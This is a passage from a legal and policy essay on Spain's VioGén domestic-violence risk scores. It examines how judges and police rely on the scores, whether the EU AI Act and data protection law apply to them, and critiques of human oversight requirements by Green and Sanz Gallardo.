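In both countries, a judge who wants to avoid blame has a reason to be cautious. A bail judge who releases a man who then kills someone can expect to be named in the news, but if she jails a man who would have behaved perfectly, nobody can prove that he would have. Protection orders are broadly similar. After Lina Guillén died, social media users attacked the judge who had refused her an order, while a man who is wrongly ordered to stay away from his former partner gets no headlines.

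Judges probably have a stronger incentive to be cautious with protection orders than with pretrial release. The woman has asked this judge for help, so if she is killed, everyone knows which judge turned her down. A released defendant may harm a stranger whom nobody could have identified in advance. Caution also has milder consequences in Spain. A restraining order is serious because it can force a man out of his home and away from his children, but pretrial detention takes away his liberty altogether and uses up a place in jail. If the order fails, people will mostly ask why the police didn't enforce it.

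A low score gives the judge some cover for the riskier choice. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the man will seriously harm the woman if she refuses. Let R be what it would cost her to have refused wrongly, in blame and in conscience, and G what it would cost her to have granted an order that was not needed. If she were guided only by these costs, she would grant the order when

p > G / (R + G)

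With R nine times as large as G, she grants it at any risk above 10%. Suppose she can say afterwards that the police had rated the case low, and this reduces R to four times G. Her threshold rises to 20%. A woman whose risk she puts at 15% now goes home without an order, although the score has not changed the judge's opinion of the danger at all. (The law asks her to decide on the evidence, so this describes a temptation and not how she is supposed to reason.)

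A high score, by contrast, discourages judges from refusing an order, because a refusal against police advice would look much worse if the woman were then killed. Judges might therefore follow high scores more often than low ones, even if they thought both equally reliable. This selective use of the score would protect women more often than it harmed them, but it would be dangerous in doubtful cases where the score was low.

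Researchers could test how much fear of blame affects judges by comparing rulings before and after a well-known killing. If Málaga's judges began granting more orders to women with low and medium scores after Guillén's death in February 2025, without any change in the cases before them, fear of blame would be a likely explanation. Judging by infoLibre's national figures, the grant rate rose by only about one percentage point between 2024 and 2025, but a change in one city's courts would not show up in a national average.

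## What the law requires of the human who reviews a score

A Spanish judge must decide on a protection order from the evidence, and fear of blame doesn't justify relying on the police score. The criminal procedure law doesn't explain how to interpret the score, and the ministry's instruction covers little more than when officers may raise it. European law goes further, because the EU's AI Act sets conditions for human review of certain tools, and data protection and human rights law limit how far a police force can leave a decision to a formula.

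### Whether a weighted sum is an AI system

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the definition, under which a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. VioGén could therefore qualify even though it does not learn from its results.

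The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to "infer" how to generate outputs. A formula that adds up fixed points may not meet that definition, because it follows a rule that people wrote. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out such rules, and the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude basic data processing and simple prediction methods. It seems wrong to call the Basque EPV-R scale machine inference when an officer could add up the score by hand.

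The argument for including VioGén is stronger if researchers got its weights by fitting a statistical model to past cases, because a computer would then have worked out part of the formula from data. Outsiders can't tell whether they did. In 2023, García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez thought the formula might be just an average of the items. They also noted the ministry's December 2020 announcement that it would bring in AI software to find new risk indicators.

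A fixed sum with weights that people chose probably falls outside the Act. This is awkward because a woman rated low risk gets the same few phone calls whether a sum or a neural network produced the rating. It also gives the ministry a reason to keep the simpler formula, because adopting the artificial intelligence that the Crímina team is studying would clearly make it subject to the Act's duties. Sanz Gallardo treats VioGén as high-risk AI, but her reading of the Act depends on its definition of AI, which she does not discuss.

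### High-risk tools and banned ones

If VioGén or its successor does count as AI, it is almost certainly high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes tools police use to assess "the risk of a natural person becoming the victim of criminal offences". A separate entry, listed in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers tools that set priorities for sending police to emergencies, so using risk levels to decide which call to answer first might fall under both.

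Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider of a tool, meaning whoever develops it, cannot take it off the high-risk list by adding a human who makes the final decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with being high-risk. The State Secretariat's "red line", that an algorithm cannot decide alone, would therefore not exempt VioGén. In its draft examples, the Commission calls domestic violence risk tools a "classic example" of the list's entry on victims and says they profile people, which rules out the exemption for tools that pose no significant risk. The examples also include a tool for judges who issue or maintain restraining orders.

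Some crime predictions are illegal even if a human reviews them. Since February 2025, article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit an offence. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime.

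A woman's risk score is also a prediction about a particular man, and some of its items describe his character. VioGén seems to fall outside the ban on predictions based solely on profiling, because an assessment begins with a report of violence or threats and the officer must check the account where possible. The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its examples for a tool that scores young suspects after their arrest, when facts already connect them to an offence. The ban would apply to a force that scored men nobody had reported, using their age, debts and address.

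The exception is less useful for VioGén, because it concerns a crime that someone may have committed, while VioGén estimates what a man will do next. The word "already" in the exception means that the human needs a factual basis before the tool adds anything, so an officer could not make a banned prediction lawful merely by confirming it afterwards.

### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk tools do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

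VioGén may have even longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that tools already in use have a grace period. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied to such tools only if their design changed significantly after the start date, though public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If that rule still holds, new forms from the current revision could count as an existing tool if they go into service before December 2027, while the same forms introduced after the start date would have to comply at once.

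The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that already applied. Providers and organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, which a police force could probably do with an online course.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the tool in a way that enables reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, and stop the system.

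VioGén's one-sided override fits badly with that last point, since officers can't lower a level by hand. The ministry could reply that, under the Act, oversight must be appropriate and proportionate and is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A rule that lets officers add protection but not remove it serves the woman's safety. But the man has fundamental rights too, and a high level brings random checks on his movements. A court might well accept the rule at low and medium levels, where police do little to the man, but be less comfortable with it at the top of the scale.

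Understanding the tool's limits is a more practical problem. An officer needs to know, for example, that the form has no item for strangulation and that a frightened woman's silence can lower the score, but probably doesn't need to know how every item is weighted. The judge in Málaga apparently treated a medium risk level as a reason to refuse protection. To interpret that level, the judge needed to know how few women score higher.

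Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. It omits selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits what one already believes, which may be just as common among officers and judges. The duty is also one of awareness, and an officer who is aware of automation bias may still accept every risk level the system assigns because she has other women waiting to be seen.

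*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that regulators still lack clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether a reviewer recognises automation bias, and warns that tests will be complex to develop. One possible test would mix files with wrong risk levels into an officer's training cases. If officers corrected only 3 of 20 planted errors, the ministry would know that a warning on the screen was not enough. A VioGén test would also have to include interviews, since much of the error enters there.

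The Act does not require a second person to review a risk score. It requires one only for tools that identify people from biometric data, such as faces. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police from this rule.

### What the police force must provide

Article 26 requires whoever uses the tool to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For VioGén, the police forces would be the users and the ministry the provider, though the ministry also directs the two national forces.

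The requirement of "necessary support" could help an officer responsible for 100 victims, who can hardly have it now. But the same article leaves the force free to organise its own resources for oversight, so a union would struggle to derive a maximum caseload from it. The requirement of "authority" is easier to apply. An officer has less authority than the override rule suggests if their commander complains about every extra patrol.

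Some less prominent duties may matter more. One requires a force that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. In VioGén the input is mostly the officer's answers, so an interview without an interpreter, or with an exhausted woman who wants to go home, could breach the Act even if the officer carefully reviewed the resulting risk level.

Forces must also report serious incidents to the provider and the supervisory authorities. Under the Act, these include an incident or malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a death. A killing after a low score could qualify, and the authorities might then receive information that the ministry has refused to give journalists. However, the duty does not cover sensitive operational police data, and the ministry might apply that exception broadly.

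Forces must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, which can be too short for a review of how an officer handled a score. Some women were killed more than a year after their first assessment, and by then a force that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted that record. Logs of access to the files can also help investigate misuse. An article in *Boletín Comisión de Violencia de Género* (2025), the bulletin of the judges' association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia, describes a criminal investigation of six local police officers in Granada for allegedly opening a woman's VioGén file repeatedly without authorisation. The woman was the former partner of a sub-inspector in their force.

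### When a score counts as the decision

Data protection law already covers risk scores, whether they are produced by AI or by simple addition. For police and criminal courts, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies. Article 11 bans decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Spain's version, in Organic Law 7/2021, requires the authorisation to have the rank of a statute, so an instruction from the Interior Ministry is not enough.

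In December 2023, a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union made it less safe to assume that VioGén falls outside the ban because an officer fills in the form and validates the level. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and arose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a similar ban. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency would not reveal how it had weighted the data, and argued that it only supplied information, while the bank made the decision.

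The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the credit agency would not have to give one and the lender could not explain a formula it did not know.

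The reasoning fits VioGén's police measures fairly well. The ministry controls the formula, and the officer who validates a "low" risk level can't tell the woman how the formula weighted her answers. The measures for each level are compulsory minimums, so the police draw strongly on the level by design. This requirement is better evidence of their reliance on it than the old 95% acceptance rate. A low level can mean no patrols, which surely affects a woman significantly.

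There are two reasons to doubt that the SCHUFA ruling would extend to VioGén. First, SCHUFA's computer calculated its score from data it held, whereas an officer judges whether the man is intensely jealous before VioGén calculates anything, so a court could find substantial human involvement at the start. Second, the ruling interpreted the GDPR, and the Court might read the Directive more cautiously because police sometimes have to act within minutes. But the wording of the two laws is very close, and the gap in protection is at least as serious for someone who wants a police patrol as for someone who wants a loan.

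Protection orders are different because judges in general probably don't draw on the score as strongly as the German banks did. Courts seem to grant orders to many women with low scores. A judge who refused every woman scored below "high" would be drawing on the score that strongly, but the woman's best remedy would be to appeal on the evidence.

European guidance has long tried to exclude token review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites guidance from EU data protection authorities that oversight must be meaningful and not a gesture. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that the decision is really automated. That would be a poor rule for VioGén. Officers could satisfy it by raising one in five risk levels at random, and a more accurate formula would look more suspicious than a bad one because officers would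 agree with it more often.

### The British rule on meaningful involvement

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful.

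The British statute is clearer than the EU Directive about rubber-stamping, but it gives police more freedom to automate decisions. The Directive requires a law that authorises a solely automated decision, whereas the statute generally lets police take one if they provide safeguards, such as telling the person, hearing their objections and arranging human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

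Officers who use the DASH checklist set the grade themselves, so their involvement is clearly meaningful, even if the grade is poor. If a British force bought a formula like Spain's VioGén and its officers accepted every risk level within a few seconds, the decisions would probably count as automated, though they could still be lawful with the safeguards. A right to contest a level is little use to a frightened woman unless somebody explains what the level means and helps her object. In Spain, police reassess a woman's risk when she brings new information, and she does not have to argue that a machine made the decision.

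### The State's duty to find out

Article 51 of the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe human rights treaty on violence against women that Spain has ratified, requires an assessment of the risk of death, the seriousness of the situation and the risk of repeated violence. VioGén's two calculations correspond to the risk of death and the risk of repeated violence. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez describe the system as Spain's way of carrying out the article.

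The Convention gives the duty to assess risk to "all relevant authorities" and does not require a numerical score. A judge who simply adopts the police risk level, or a forensic doctor who copies the police answers into a second form, has therefore not fulfilled their own part of that duty.

The European Court of Human Rights explained what a proper assessment involves in *Kurt v. Austria*, a Grand Chamber judgment of June 2021. In May 2012 a woman reported her husband for rape and for making threats, including threats to kill their children. Police barred him from the family home and from her parents' home. Three days later he went to his son's school and fatally shot the boy. The mother argued that the authorities should have detained the father.

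She lost by ten votes to seven. The majority found that the authorities had responded quickly and assessed the danger properly, and that they could not have seen a real and immediate risk to the boy's life from what they knew at the time. But the Court set a standard that all states now have to meet. When someone reports domestic violence, the authorities must react immediately and carry out an autonomous, proactive and comprehensive assessment. If they find a real and immediate risk to life, they must take adequate measures against it.

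"Autonomous" and "proactive" mean that the police have to collect information themselves and cannot rely only on how the victim sees the risk, although her view is an important starting point. If a woman says only that her husband took her car keys, the police can't defend a low score by saying that she mentioned nothing else. They would need to have looked for witnesses, earlier reports and weapons.

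The Court thought that standard checklists based on sound research can help make an assessment comprehensive, and it stressed training. It also expected authorities to identify everyone who might be in danger. This matters in the Castellón case, where the psychologist who reported her husband survived but her two daughters died. A score could assess the mother's risk correctly and still miss the risk to her children.

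*Kurt* supports the use of forms like VioGén's, but a risk level based on one hurried interview would not meet its standard, even if the officer could change the level. The Spanish court that awarded compensation in 2020 took a similar view of officers who had filled in the form and done nothing more. Both courts looked mostly at the investigation. The AI Act's oversight rules, by contrast, deal with how a reviewer handles a finished output, though the most useful thing she could do may be to go back and ask another question.

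### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks rules like article 14 are based on a mistake. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines the term, though together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the tool and weigh all the relevant information.

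Green first objects that people mostly can't do this. They struggle to tell good scores from bad ones, explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training. He also sees a problem in the task itself, because governments adopt a tool that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to detect its mistakes, which is harder than making their own predictions.

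Green's second objection is that a rule people cannot follow still reassures the public, so agencies can introduce tools that they would otherwise have to improve or drop. It also shifts blame to the person who reviews the tool's output. When police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green puts more of the responsibility on the chief and the companies that supplied a system known to perform badly on Black faces.

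Green finds the same weakness in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court warned about the tool's flaws and trusted judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has no purpose unless it is allowed to change sentences, so it needs to be good enough to do that.

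This is a strong criticism of the court's reasoning, but its two options do not cover every case. A score can be one reason among several and change the outcome in a few cases without deciding any case alone. It can also change what a judge does before she rules. A high score might lead her to ask for a forensic report, and her order would then depend on that report.

### How far the criticism applies to VioGén

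Green would require agencies to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the tool is sound and that people working with it make better decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. He prefers these requirements to simply removing the human. The more discretion a decision needs and the less trustworthy the tool, the smaller the tool's role should be.

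VioGén would have trouble passing this test. Its developers have published measures of accuracy, but the current formula is secret, and no published study compares officers who see the risk level with officers who use the same questions without seeing one. Green would probably let officers use the form but withhold the level until somebody had run that comparison. Requiring the comparison would be a reasonable condition for the next version, which the State Secretariat has to decide on anyway. Withdrawing the present levels in the meantime would be riskier than keeping them, because more than 100,000 active cases still need sorting.

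One objection to Green is that unaided judgement also has errors and biases. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez recall that Spanish officers used to predict risk by their "nose". An officer who thinks that foreign women exaggerate can act on that belief more freely without a form. Green accepts that discretion can lead to biased and arbitrary treatment, and in his experiments people predicted better with a score than without one. His evidence therefore counts against relying on reviewers to catch errors, but it doesn't show that women would be safer if officers had no score.

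A common standard also has benefits besides accuracy. Two women who give the same answers in Jaén and Madrid get the same risk level, and a commander can compare their cases. Researchers can find a fault in one formula more easily than in the habits of thousands of officers. But a fault in the formula affects every station. If the form has no item for strangulation, it underrates the danger to women who have been strangled wherever it is used, whereas some officers working without it would have recognised that danger.

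Green would repair a tool that lacks an item rather than count on overrides. The ministry is doing so, but the repair has taken years, and until it is finished, an officer who raises the level may be the only safeguard a woman has. Green calls overrides harmful partly because American judges used them to jail more people than the tool recommended. But in Spain, raising the level brings a woman patrols and an interview, which can be worthwhile even if most of these women would not have been attacked again.

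The 2020 judgment partly supports Green on blame, since the court faulted the officers and not the formula. But the ministry paid the compensation, which gave the institution a reason to improve. A written rule on training and support could add to that pressure, because a family could then ask why an untrained officer was reviewing scores. Article 26 may therefore help Green's cause more than article 14, provided courts read it as a duty on the force and not as a standard for blaming the officer.

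### The argument from judicial independence

While Green worries that people fail to correct a score, Sanz Gallardo worries that the score has already shaped how a judge sees the case, even if the judge is free to depart from it. The risk level arrives with the police file, reduces a complicated story to a single word, and carries technical authority. Sanz Gallardo is less concerned that the score will replace the judge than that it will reduce the judge's control over what she knows.

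She relies on article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal, and on article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees effective judicial protection. She reads both as requiring judges to base their decisions on information they can understand and verify. She also cites a 2023 opinion by a Council of Europe body of judges, which links independence to a judge's ability to control the reasoning behind a decision. On this view, a secret formula interferes with independence even if no law makes its result binding.

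The argument depends on how much "independence" covers. Courts usually ask whether the judge is under pressure, and a police report that she is free to ignore doesn't look like pressure. Judges also rely on other evidence they can't verify, such as a DNA analysis, but they can call the DNA expert to court, and each side can question the method. Nobody can question VioGén's current weights, so the woman can't show that the formula undervalues the threats against her, and the man can't show that it overvalues his unemployment, if it does. This looks more like a problem with the right to a fair hearing, which article 6 also protects, and the argument is easier to defend on that ground.

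Judicial independence is at stake in one respect. The Interior Ministry, which is part of the executive, can change the weights or cut-offs for the whole country, and so influence more hearings than a minister could by telephoning judges. If it raised the cut-off between low and medium risk to save patrols, thousands of judges' files would show a lower risk level, and the judges would have no way of noticing the change.

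Her evidence that the levels bind people in practice is weaker, because the 95% acceptance rate she cites is for officers, not judges. Even without VioGén, the judge would receive a file that someone else had shaped. An officer's remark that a woman "did not seem frightened" can also influence a hearing, and it is harder to examine than a list of 35 answers.

The best reply to Sanz Gallardo is that the judge can ask the woman about each of those answers. If the report also gave the weight of every answer, how close the total was to the next level and how often women with that total suffer new violence, the judge could check whether a single doubtful "no" had kept the case at low. The ministry might object that people would learn to manipulate the score, although neither the woman nor the man fills in the form and the Basque scale's points have been public since 2010.
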